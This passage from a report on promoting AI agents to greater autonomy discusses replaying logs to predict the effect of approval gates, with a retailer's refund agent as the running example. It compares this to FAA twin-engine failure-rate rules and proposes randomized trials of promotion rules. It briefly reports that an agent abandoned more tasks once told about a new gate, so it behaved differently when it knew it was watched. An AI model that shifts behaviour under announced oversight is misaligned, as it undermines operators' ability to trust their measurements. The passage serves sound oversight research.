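The log alone was not enough to decide either case. Rerunning only the runs that each gate would have interrupted led to the right decision in both cases, and it took about half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to do the same. This comparison assumes the operator already has the log and the saved states.

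This method is harder to apply to promotions than to demotions. A permissive system's log shows which actions a stricter gate would have stopped, but a strict system's log can't show what would have happened if the blocked actions had gone ahead. Removing the approval requirement for refunds makes the system more permissive. Runs in which staff approved a proposal unchanged would have gone the same way without the approval step. The retailer has to check what each rejected or edited proposal would have paid and count the wrong refunds as failures.

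The method also assumes that the agent doesn't react to the change. When the researchers announced the gate in the agent's instructions, the agent abandoned more tasks than the replay had predicted.

The experiments covered open models with 14 and 27 billion parameters and harm rates far above the retailer's. The researchers accepted a prediction within 1.5 percentage points of the live result, which is three times the 0.5 percent failure rate that a 99.5 percent bar allows. The method may help a retailer rule out a bad update cheaply, but it is much too imprecise to confirm that an update meets the bar.

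### The precedent of twin-engine airliners

Aviation regulators have long tied authority to a failure rate that the operator must keep measuring. A twin-engine airliner that loses an engine has to reach an airport using its remaining engine. Section 121.161 of the US Federal Aviation Regulations therefore requires these aircraft to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at single-engine speed, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved the airline for extended operations (ETOPS).

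Approval comes in steps, and the acceptable rate of engine shutdowns falls as the permitted distance grows. Section 121.374 sets these limits on an airline's average over the past 12 months (with an exception for the North Pacific):

| Approved distance from an airport | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Equivalent to one shutdown in |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 hours |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.03 | About 33,000 hours |
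| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 hours |

An airline that exceeds its engine shutdown limit must look for common causes across its operations and send the FAA a report, including any corrective action, within 30 days. It doesn't automatically lose its approval, which is sensible because an airline can exceed the limit by chance. For example, ten twin-engine aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year produce 80,000 engine hours. If their true shutdown rate is 0.02 per 1,000 engine hours, they will still exceed the 180-minute limit in about one year in five.

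The scheme works because a shutdown is usually a near miss. At a rate of 0.02, the remaining engine has about a 6 in 100,000 chance of failing during a three-hour diversion, if the two failures are independent. Regulators can therefore count shutdowns, which happen often enough to measure, instead of waiting for a disaster. The search for common causes checks the scheme's weak point, the assumption that the failures are independent. The retailer's closest equivalent to the shutdown count would be the number of forbidden database writes that its permission system blocks.

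Section 21.4 also requires manufacturers to track shutdowns across the worldwide fleet, which gives far more data than one airline could collect. An agent developer could similarly pool failures across its customers. The pooled rate would be less informative than the one for aircraft, because aircraft of one type share a design, while two retailers using the same model may have different prompts, tools and refund policies.

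### Evidence that the rules reduce harm

None of the agent schemes compared here has measurements showing that its promotion rule reduces harm. Jarmak describes the wider accountability literature as mostly surveys, frameworks and position papers, with little measurement from systems in use.

The closest thing to field evidence is a Cloud Security Alliance account of an unnamed healthcare IT team. After a near miss with an automated workflow that had too many permissions, the team gave a new agent read-only access for two weeks, then let it propose fixes for people to approve. Staff accepted more than 95 percent of its recommendations unchanged. The alliance reports lower risk and faster work, but gives no incident counts from before or after and no comparison with another team. People were still approving every action when the account ends, so it provides no evidence about agents that act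 alone.

An operator with many shops could test whether written promotion rules reduce failures. It could choose at random which shops promote agents under a written rule and which leave the decision to managers, then audit random samples of refunds in both groups. To detect a fall in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, it would need to check about 4,700 refunds in each group. A single retailer with 100 refunds a week would take nearly two years to process enough refunds for both groups, but a large platform could do it in days.
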